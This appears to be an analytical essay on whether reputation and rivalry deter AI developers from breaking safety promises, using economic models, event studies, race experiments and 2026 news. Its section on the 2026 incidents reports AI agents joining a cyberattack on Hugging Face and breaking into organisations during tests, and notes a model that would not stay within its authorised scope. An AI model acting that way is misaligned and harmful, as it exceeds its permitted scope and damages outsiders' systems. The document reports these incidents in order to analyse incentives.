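Users of a weakened model at least get worse answers, but they can't discover a skipped safety test by using the model. Even an accident may reveal little. Shapiro points out in his thesis that the owner of a car that holds up well in an accident can't tell whether the car was well built or the accident was mild.

If the developer has promised to publish the results, anyone can compare them with the list of tests it promised. When test results stay private, or a developer uses a model only internally, q depends almost entirely on staff and invited testers.

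One consideration works in the opposite direction. A skipped test remains skipped, so someone can reveal it years later, whereas a developer can stop substituting a weaker model and leave auditors nothing to measure. The no-breach condition counts only discovery by the next month and so understates the risk of a lasting secret. If the chance of exposure is q in every month until it happens, the q in the condition should become

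q / (1 − (1 − q) × δ)

because each later month adds another chance, discounted for the wait.

### The example with imperfect discovery

For the less patient developer in the invented example, cutting q, the monthly chance of discovery, from 1 to 0.1 reduces the expected loss from $1.94 billion to $194 million. When q is 0.1, customers take ten months on average to discover a continuing breach. The table assumes that the developer loses the whole rent on discovery, and that customers discover each month's breach by the next month or never.

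| Chance of discovery by next month | Expected loss | Serving a weaker model (gains $50 million a month) | Skipping tests (gains $300 million once) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.94 billion | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| 10% | $194 million | Does not pay | Pays |
| 2% | $39 million | Pays | Pays |

A 10 percent chance of discovery is probably too low an estimate if the developer switches all requests to a clearly weaker model, since millions of users would see the difference. It may be too high for a switch affecting 1 percent of requests, because the 2025 fault began at about that size and took weeks to stand out. But such a small switch would gain the developer only $500,000 a month, and a chance of discovery (q) of 0.03 percent would be enough to deter it. In this example, reputation deters the developer fairly well from replacing the advertised model, even when discovery is unlikely.

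Whether skipping tests is profitable depends on how long customers would care. Suppose the chance of exposure is 1 percent a month. If only exposure in the first month matters, the expected loss is $19 million, far less than the $300 million gain from skipping the tests. If exposure at any later date would also destroy the whole rent, the expected loss is $331 million, slightly more than the gain, and the developer keeps its promise. If customers stop caring after six months because a newer model has replaced the untested one, the expected loss is about $101 million, and skipping the tests is profitable again.

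## Estimate how much business a discovered breach costs

So far, the developer in the invented example loses its whole reputation rent once customers learn of a breach. The real loss is likely to be smaller, because some customers won't hear the news, some won't mind, and others will find it too expensive to switch. If only 30 percent of the rent disappears (s = 0.3), the developer's expected loss falls by 70 percent.

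Economists have estimated comparable losses in other industries by looking at what happens to a company's share price when its misconduct comes to light.

### Separating lost trust from fines

An event study compares how a company's shares move when news breaks with how they usually move with the market. Suppose a company worth $10 billion usually gains 1.2 percent on a day when the market gains 1 percent. Its misconduct becomes public on such a day, and its shares fall 3 percent. The abnormal return is −4.2 percent, so the news cost shareholders $420 million. If investors expect $100 million in fines and compensation and $20 million in repairs, the remaining $300 million is the estimated loss of reputation, which represents the worse terms on which customers, suppliers and lenders will deal with the company from then on.

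Because the estimate is a remainder, it includes any error in the other figures. It is also wrong if the news leaks out gradually, as it often does in the United States, where an investigation, a fine and a lawsuit may follow one another over several years. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) avoided this problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011. Financial regulators there normally announced a case only once, after setting the penalty, and investors rarely sued afterwards. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of 341 announcements, all about listed companies with known penalties and no sign of a leak or of other company news.

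Share prices can still mislead because they reflect investors' guesses about what customers will do, and those guesses may be wrong. Part of a fall may also reflect profit the company loses because it has to stop the misconduct. Armour and colleagues checked for this and found that share-price losses were no larger when the misconduct had clearly been profitable. Researchers also see only the companies that regulators caught.

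A single company's share price moves too much to reveal a loss of a few percent, so event studies average over many companies. Anthropic's shares, for example, fell below their listing price soon after their debut and then rose to 45 percent above it, according to Hindustan Times. They began trading in November 2026, after that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI's shares are not listed.

### Wrongs against customers and investors

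Jarrell and Peltzman (*The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, 1985) studied 63 car recalls from 1975 to 1981 and estimated that the makers' market value fell by about twelve times the direct cost of the recalls. Jovanovic (*Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, 2021) estimated that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value. Jovanovic fitted the model behind this estimate to the size of the share-price fall relative to recall costs, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

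Accounting fraud appears to cost companies far more. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, followed 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. Among the 384 with enough data, legal penalties explained 8.8 percent of the total loss and the correction of false accounts 24.5 percent. Karpoff and colleagues attributed the other 66.6 percent to lost reputation, which would be roughly a quarter of a company's value.

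About half of those 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended. Karpoff and colleagues think this makes their estimate too low, since they couldn't observe losses after trading stopped. But some of the loss they attribute to reputation may instead reflect investors learning that the business was weaker than even its corrected accounts implied.

The British losses were much smaller. In 26 cases where a company wronged its customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products, its shares fell 2.62 percent on average. Fines and compensation accounted for 0.31 percentage points, leaving a reputational loss of 2.31 percent.

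### Wrongs against outsiders

In the other 14 British cases, the victims were people who did not deal with the company. For example, banks had failed to guard against money laundering, or traders had moved market prices. Regulators fined these companies more heavily relative to their size, yet their shares rose by 0.24 percent on average, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. Customers had no reason to expect worse treatment.

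Pollution also mainly harms outsiders. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little of the loss could be due to reputation. According to a summary of the same title by Mirova, an asset management firm, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share prices over two days, but the fines were known for only 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, share prices fell by less and the reputational penalty was still insignificant.

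So investors seem to punish companies for wronging customers or investors but barely for wronging outsiders, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 when Armour and colleagues accounted for company size, industry and the financial crisis. They also cite a study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier research. In a column for the economic policy website VoxEU, they concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are outsiders.

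For AI, this suggests that s depends on the promise. A developer that secretly serves a weaker model cheats its customers, while one that skips a safety test may mainly endanger people who aren't its customers. But the comparison with money laundering is inexact, because a bank that fails to stop money laundering can still look after its customers' deposits, whereas an AI agent that attacks a stranger's computers might also damage a customer's. Customers could reasonably treat such an attack as information about what they are buying.

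### From share prices to the share lost

The British figure is a share of a company's whole value, while s is a share of only the part that depends on trust. If reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a company's value and a discovered wrong against customers removes 2.31 percent of that value, dividing the loss by the reputation gives an s of about 0.28. This calculation is crude because it combines a figure from mostly financial British companies with a model of recalls. The same division gives more than 1 for accounting fraud, which would mean the whole reputation is gone, and about zero for wrongs against outsiders.

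An s of 0.3 for cheating customers is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but it may be too high for the largest developers. In the British cases, a company ten times larger lost about 0.9 percentage points less of its value, although this effect disappeared in some checks. The largest company in the sample was worth £108 billion, so the estimate can't be confidently extended to developers worth over a trillion dollars.

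A share-price estimate already allows for customers who come back, because investors price in the recovery. An assessor who counts departing customers instead has to adjust for those who return. For the less patient developer in the invented example, a complete boycott that ends after three months is equivalent to an s of only 0.14.

### The incidents of 2026

METR, which tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. Anthropic's IPO prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what AI acting on its own can lead to, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks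 to humanity* (2026).

These incidents may or may not have broken a promise, a question California's lawsuit raises about OpenAI. Either way, the direct victims were outsiders, so the earlier studies would predict little lost business.

The available sales figures neither confirm nor refute that prediction. In the table, the second-quarter revenues are calculated from the reported growth rates.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
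|---|---|---|
| **Revenue, April to June** | About $6.7 billion | About $11.5 billion |
| **Revenue, July to September** | $10 billion (unnamed source) | $16.96 billion (company figure) |
| **Operating loss, July to September** | $10.9 billion (unnamed source) | $567 million (company figure) |
| **Annualised revenue, end of September** | About $50 billion (company figure given to investors) | $71 billion |
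| **Latest annualised revenue** | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) | $81 billion, end of October |

Auditors do not normally check quarterly or annualised figures like these. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the revenue figure to a person familiar with the matter, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) takes the operating loss from a similar source. PYMNTS also reports that OpenAI told investors it had about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, slightly more than in the second quarter, so subscribers did not leave en masse over the summer.

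The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Changes in accounting can also look like the effect of a scandal. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, a weak source, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was revised from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of how it was calculated. Anyone who compared a September report of $70 billion with the November figure would see a large drop that may never have happened.

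### Why growth can hide a loss

OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50 percent in the quarter of the Hugging Face attack, while Anthropic's growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent in the quarter when it disclosed its own incidents. These figures don't show that the scandal cost OpenAI nothing, or that it caused Anthropic's slowdown. OpenAI had cut prices and released new models, including GPT-6, which sold well from September. Its sales then stalled in October and November, and people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal mainly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2.

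Rapid growth can easily hide a loss of this size. In the invented example, a developer with the best model earns $500 million a month, of which $100 million depends on trust. If s is 0.3, a discovered breach costs it $30 million a month, or 6 percent of its profit. If profit were otherwise growing by 50 percent a quarter, it would return to its old level in about two weeks. The quarterly results would look excellent, even though the developer would be earning 6 percent less than it would have without the breach.

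An assessor therefore has to compare actual sales with what the developer would have sold without the scandal. One possible baseline is a forecast made before the news broke. The amount by which OpenAI missed its internal outlook in November can't be used to estimate s, because that outlook was for the fourth quarter and so probably already reflected the July attack.

Data on customers' day-to-day choices would be better. Platforms that offer models from several developers could show whether a developer's share of traffic fell in the days after a disclosure, provided no new model or price cut came at the same time. Rivals' sales are an imperfect baseline because a customer who switches between them counts twice, as a loss for one developer and a gain for the other. They are also unreliable if the news damages trust in the whole industry. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents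 within weeks of each other, so neither is an unaffected baseline for the other.

### Costs other than lost sales

Anthropic warns investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and business, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. The warning is little evidence of how large the harm would be. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

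Some of the harm could come from people other than customers. Regulators may seek penalties, as California is doing in court against OpenAI. Staff may leave, or want higher pay to work for a company they no longer trust. Investors may ask for better terms, which matters most to a developer that depends on their money. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027.

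Delays can be expensive too. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its model training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. In the invented example, a month's delay to a new model costs $300 million in profit, so a two-week delay would cost about $150 million.

An assessor should count a delay as a penalty only if it follows from the discovery of a breach. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a developer had promised to release only models that pass such tests, the delay would be a cost of keeping that promise. That cost belongs in G, the gain from breach, because the developer could have avoided it by breaking the promise.

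With F standing for the one-off costs of being found out, the no-breach condition becomes

G ≤ q × (s × R/ρ + F)

### The example with partial losses

The less patient developer, with a 10 percent chance of discovery, had an expected loss of $194 million when customers took away the whole rent. If they take away only 30 percent of it (s = 0.3), the expected loss falls to $58 million. A two-week delay after discovery would add about $14 million, allowing for the month's wait.

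The table leaves out such one-off costs. Its last column uses an invented s of 0.05, for a breach that mainly endangers outsiders.

| | Whole rent lost (s = 1) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss at a 10% chance of discovery** | $194 million | $58 million | $10 million |
| **Chance of discovery needed to deter serving a weaker model** | 2.6% | 8.6% | 52% |
| **Chance of discovery needed to deter skipping tests** | 15% | 52% | No chance is high enough |

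Serving a weaker model gains the developer $50 million a month. At s = 0.3 and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss is slightly larger than that, so the developer keeps its promise not to do so. Skipping the tests gains $300 million, which makes it easily profitable under the same conditions. If the breach mainly endangers outsiders and s is 0.05, even certain discovery would cost the developer only $97 million, so lost business alone could not deter it from skipping the tests.

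The risk of exposure at any time is a stronger deterrent, but a smaller s weakens it too. With a 1 percent chance of exposure each month, lowering s to 0.3 cuts the expected loss from skipping the tests from $331 million to $99 million, which is no longer enough to deter the developer.

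## Check for a last round or a prize larger than the reputation

After the steps so far, the less patient developer in the invented example expects to lose $58 million from a breach. This estimate depends on the developer still wanting its customers' business next month, and on the breach gaining it only money saved or an earlier release. Reputation might not deter a developer that expects no further business, or one that sees a breach as a way to win something far more valuable than its reputation.

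### A known end date

The repeated sale described at the start fails if everyone knows which month is the last. Klein and Leffler say in a footnote that no price premium is high enough to prevent this. In the last month, customers will pay only the price of a poor-quality product, so the month before becomes the last one in which the firm could earn a premium. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier month, back to the first sale.

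In the starting example, the monthly rent is $100 million, and skipping the tests gains the developer $300 million. The developer runs the tests when four months of rent are still to come, because skipping them would lose it $390 million, but skips them when three months are left, because it would then lose only $294 million. Customers who can do the same calculation stop paying for trust at that point, so the rent ends a few months sooner than the developer had assumed. The developer then has a reason to skip the tests a few months earlier still, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start.

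This requires customers to know a date beyond which the firm will not produce. Klein and Leffler conclude that a premium can still work if customers know only that firms don't last forever. Some customers will buy from a firm in its last month and get cheated, but buying can still be worthwhile on average. An uncertain end only raises h, the monthly chance that the relationship ends, and the $58 million already allows for an h of 3 percent.

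Nobody knows when, or whether, AI will end the developers' present business, and forecasts differ by decades, so customers can't reason backward from an agreed end date. A developer could create a smaller last round by announcing when it will retire a model. Any promise about that model alone would then depend on customers responding to a broken promise by distrusting the next model.

A developer may also privately plan to close a service on a certain date. Its customers go on trusting it, so cooperation doesn't unravel, but the developer has less to lose with each month that passes. In the example with $58 million at stake, secretly serving a weaker model for one month gains $50 million. Because the margin is only $8 million, doing so becomes profitable about 39 months before the service closes.

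The chance that the present business will end can also change quickly, and people inside the company will probably notice first. If the developer's staff came to think that a new system had an even chance of ending it each month, h would be 50 percent. The most the developer could lose would fall from $1.94 billion to about $96 million, while customers still assumed an h of 3 percent.

### Adding a prize to the gain

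Suppose that the first company to build general AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence, would win a prize worth W today, compared with coming second. A breach that raises a developer's chance of winning by Δp then adds Δp × W to the gain from breach, and keeping the promise pays when

G + Δp × W ≤ q × (s × R/ρ + F)

If W is $1 trillion, each percentage point added to the chance of winning it is worth $10 billion. That equals the ceiling in the starting example, where customers always discover a breach and the developer loses all its reputation rent. Once the later steps reduce that ceiling to $58 million, an increase of 0.006 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 17,000, is enough to outweigh it. Nobody can estimate an effect that small. If a developer's managers believe in a trillion-dollar prize and think a breach would help them win it, an assessor can't rely on lost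 business to deter them.

A future prize is worth less today. At a discount rate of 2 percent a month, $1 trillion received in three years is worth about $490 billion now, which is still far larger than any reputation estimated so far.

A company's market value gives a rough check on W, because it includes what investors expect the company to win. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar claims, when it sold shares in November. If they gave it a one in five chance of winning, they could not have valued the prize at more than $7.5 trillion. The share price is therefore compatible with a trillion-dollar prize, but it does not prove that investors expect one.

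Δp is harder to estimate. Releasing a model a month early helps a developer win only if the contest is close or if the new model speeds up the developer's own research. Secretly serving customers a weaker model might also help by freeing chips for research. As with the planning horizon, what managers believe about the odds matters more than the true odds.

### Whether one developer could take most of the gains

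Anthropic has expressed a version of the winner-take-all belief. In 2023 TechCrunch reported that the company had predicted, in a pitch to investors, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Mowshowitz finds a related idea at the core of the 2026 prospectus, in the plan to have AI improve AI.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed in a podcast interview in February 2025. He argued that corporate buyers want several suppliers and that open-source models limit what sellers of closed models can do. Both men's companies stood to gain from their positions, since Anthropic was raising money and Microsoft sells access to many companies' models.

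So far the evidence supports Nadella's view. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, by the earlier estimate, and PitchBook expects half of a developer's lead to disappear within a year. In the invented example, having the best model instead of one a few months behind is worth $300 million a month. Four months of that is $1.2 billion, so one percentage point of it is worth only $12 million. Most of that prize is the ordinary gain from an earlier release, which G already includes, so an assessor should not count it twice.

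Those who expect a winner can reply that past imitation is weak evidence about a race in which AI does the research. If each model helped build a better one, the leader could pull away faster than others could copy it. We can't tell from the current gaps between models whether that would happen.

Trust may also help a developer to win. Governments and large companies may refuse to hand important work to a developer they have caught cheating, and the developer needs their money and data to stay in the race. If a breach raises the chance of winning by Δp while discovery lowers it by Δt, the prize contributes

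(Δp − q × Δt) × W

to the gain. Suppose skipping the tests raises the chance of winning by 1 percentage point and discovery would lower it by 5. With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the breach still raises the chance of winning by half a point on balance, worth $5 billion when W is $1 trillion. Discovery would have to lower it by more than 10 points to remove the temptation. The need for trust is therefore a strong deterrent against breaches that people are likely to find, and a weak one against skipping a test that nobody outside can observe.

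### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft, its longtime backer, once wrote a version of the last round into a contract. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* describes an "AGI clause" in the original partnership, under which Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights if OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Later terms also made the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft depend on the same event.

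The clause gave OpenAI a reason to announce general AI early. Quartz (2026) reports a revenue share of 20 percent, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. On annualised revenue of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion a year. In late 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement, which made it harder to announce prematurely.

OpenAI and Microsoft then dropped the link. Their joint statement of 27 February 2026 left the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it unchanged, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. Two months later, the companies published new terms. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* and a matching statement from Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will keep paying at the same percentage through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.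 Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyses the company, both read this as the end of the AGI clause.

The new terms suggest that Microsoft and OpenAI expect to go on doing business whether or not AGI arrives. If they are right, its arrival would not be a last round, and a developer would still have a reputation to protect afterwards. But the companies had other reasons to revise the contract. Directions on Microsoft reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business. A vague definition of AGI was also likely to lead to a lawsuit. The new terms have known end dates, in 2030 and 2032, so how the companies treat each other near those dates will depend on whether they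 expect to renew.

### When rivals do the punishing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, and more care slows the team down. The team with the highest skill minus care wins, and a disaster is more likely the less care the winner took.

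If the teams know each other's skill and think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the weaker team takes no care and the stronger one takes only as much as its lead allows. More teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

Each team in that model decides only once, so none can respond to what a rival does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in society's preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no risk of disaster while both firms' capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm's capability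 is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

An example with invented numbers shows what the firms compare. Suppose a month of racing raises a firm's profit by 4 percent and lowers its rival's by 3 percent. The safety threshold rises at half the speed of a racing firm, and a pacing firm moves at the threshold's speed. The monthly risk of disaster is the same however far above the threshold the firms are.

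A firm that slows down alone gives up 2 percent of profit growth a month. If its rival slows down too, the firm avoids half of the damage that the rival's racing would do, or 1.5 percent a month, so it gives up only 0.5 percent. These two losses are the boundaries between the three cases in Fudenberg and Koh's main result.

| Monthly risk of disaster from racing | Possible outcomes | Why |
|---|---|---|
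| **Below 0.5%** | Only racing | Both firms earn more if they race, even allowing for the risk |
| **0.5% to 2%** | Racing or pacing | Slowing down pays only if the rival slows down too |
| **Above 2%** | Only pacing | Slowing down pays even if the rival keeps racing |

A monthly risk of 0.5 percent amounts to about 6 percent over a year, and a monthly risk of 2 percent to about 21 percent. In the middle case, both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

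A higher shared risk favours pacing because the firms would lose their own future profits in a disaster. Patience favours pacing when the risk grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because a patient firm cares more about the dangerous later stages of a race. If the risk is the same at every distance above the threshold, as in the invented example, patience does not change the boundaries. Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because pacing firms can then move faster.

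Pacing also has to start in time. A leader only a little above the threshold may pause while safety research and its rival catch up, but a leader far above it loses too much by waiting and keeps racing despite the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing with a version of the grim trigger, in which each paces as long as the other does and both race forever once either departs from the plan. The model has no customers who could stop buying from a firm that broke its word, so a firm that secretly speeds up risks only a disaster and its rival's response. An assessor can't add the threat of that response to the reputation rent, and the threat doesn't deter a developer from serving its customers a weaker model. But it could support a promise to slow down even when customers wouldn't enforce one.

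The threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress. Developers often test models internally for months before release, and Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed delay before a rival sees a new model. In the invented example, a firm that races for six months before its rival notices gains a lead equal to three months of racing, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With a discount rate of 2 percent a month, their formula implies that pacing survives a delay of up to about 24 months if the monthly risk of disaster is 1 percent, but only about four and a half months if the risk is 0.6 percent. If the risk is above 2 percent, pacing survives any delay. When progress is hidden, though, joint racing is also a possible outcome at every level of risk.

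Information about rivals has the opposite effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model, where a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this in advance. Fudenberg and Koh suggest giving outside evaluators access to internal research, which would shorten the delay.

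Doubts about whether a rival is rational can also ruin cooperation. A related paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models two firms that can stop development for good but are unsure of each other's rationality. If each has little confidence that the other is rational, both race in every equilibrium until disaster strikes. If that confidence is high, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small.

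Both papers assume that a disaster would end the firms' profits, which gives the firms a reason to avoid one. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses. For an assessor, the more important case is an accident that harms outsiders but leaves both developers in business, because the risk of one gives them no such reason to slow down. The model also has only two firms, and a third that refused to slow down would weaken the case for pacing.

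### Experiments with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant ran a company competing with one other company, and in every round each chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each cell below gives a player's own earnings for the round.

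| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

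These payoffs give a player who knows which round is last a strong incentive to choose Unsafe in it. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units. A player who switches to Unsafe in the ninth round wins the whole prize and ends with 110.4 units if there is no setback. Even in the riskiest group, the chance of a setback is only 10 percent, so the switching player averages about 99 units. The random ending weakened this incentive, since players did not know which round would be last and a rival could retaliate in the next one.

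Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. In the analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, players with a maximum risk of 60 percent behaved like those with 90 percent, and a separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often. One of the paper's captions reports the opposite, but the test statistics contradict it.

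The clearest finding, from exploratory analysis, was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because falling behind had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Since earlier choices influenced later ones in both directions, neither result establishes cause and effect.

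The experiment left out much that matters to a real developer: the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, there were no customers, and the stakes were a few pounds. Still, it suggests that people in a race pay more attention to what a rival does than to their own risk. This fits a model in which rivals either restrain each other or provoke each other into taking risks.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The figure was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The human players showed every pattern of play that the researchers identified, whereas most models showed only a few.

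The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time. Presenting the same game with a different story and code letters for the two choices changed how often the model chose Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. The larger models did not take this test and might have done better.

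In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). After Pham and colleagues described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when last. They call their findings exploratory. The findings are evidence about how particular models respond to particular prompts, and an assessor can learn almost nothing from them about how the companies that built those models would behave.

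### The 2026 calls to slow down

If developers believed that a short lead could win them a trillion dollars, they should be unwilling to give it up, but in 2026 several said they were willing. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing the frontier. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, even if it slowed their growth.

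Statements like these can matter in the middle case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm slows down if it expects the other to. But a developer that hoped to race ahead while its rivals slowed down would say the same thing. Reporters soon raised doubts. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, described other forces still pushing for acceleration, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice would be harder than reaching it. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

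*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then put off pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage of building it, until at least January, citing safety and security concerns. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026), the delay is at least six weeks and no safety incident caused it. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to work on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, which partly offsets the delay.

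If Anthropic's managers thought that each month of lead added one percentage point to their chance of a $1 trillion prize, a six-week delay would cost them about $14 billion. They may think the prize is smaller or the contest less close. They may also think the risk of disaster is high enough to justify the cost, or expect their rivals to slow down too. Any of these would make a prize less of a threat to Anthropic's promises than this example suggests, but a single delay can't show which of them is true, or what the company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

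OpenAI responded by proposing a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improve. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had also published its models' perplexity in pre-training, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and had asked other developers to do the same. Such figures could help rivals notice sooner that a developer has sped up. But according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which would make the figures hard for outsiders to compare.

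Amodei wants the law to require slower development. Among other things, he proposes that independent experts work inside each company with the same access as its employees, and that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. The wait would limit how quickly a lead could grow, and so reduce the prize.

A law would also solve a legal problem. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking cartel rules, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. The punishment in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no explicit agreement, since each firm only has to watch its rival and respond. But a developer can't always see its rivals' models, and without outside evaluators or published figures it would have to guess whether they were keeping their promises.

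## Allow for doubt about the developer's motives

We have assumed so far that the developer is strategic and that its customers know it, but real customers are less sure. Some think that a company such as Anthropic would run its safety tests whatever they cost, while others think it would skip them as soon as that became profitable. In the second family of reputation models, which grew out of a puzzle about shops, this doubt gives a strategic firm a reason to behave well.

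### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain facing a series of possible competitors. In the usual telling, the chain has a branch in each of many towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens a shop, the chain can share the market or fight with price cuts that hurt both. The payoffs below, in arbitrary units, fit the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982).

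| | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival opens, chain shares the market** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rival opens, chain fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it shares the market. As in any game with a known last round, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every rival therefore opens and the chain never fights, although common sense suggests that it should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Even a rival that had watched the chain fight fifty times would expect it to share the market next time.

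Selten did not believe real people would behave this way. He called the result a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning" and thought only a theory of limited rationality could resolve it.

### A small chance that the chain likes to fight

Kreps and Wilson kept the players fully rational and changed what the rivals know. In their model, rivals think there is a small probability p that the chain is "strong", meaning it gains by fighting. A strong chain always fights. A "weak" chain has the payoffs in the table, so it would rather share any single market, but it can fight to pass for a strong one.

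Rivals revise p by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a weak chain fights with probability f, then after a fight

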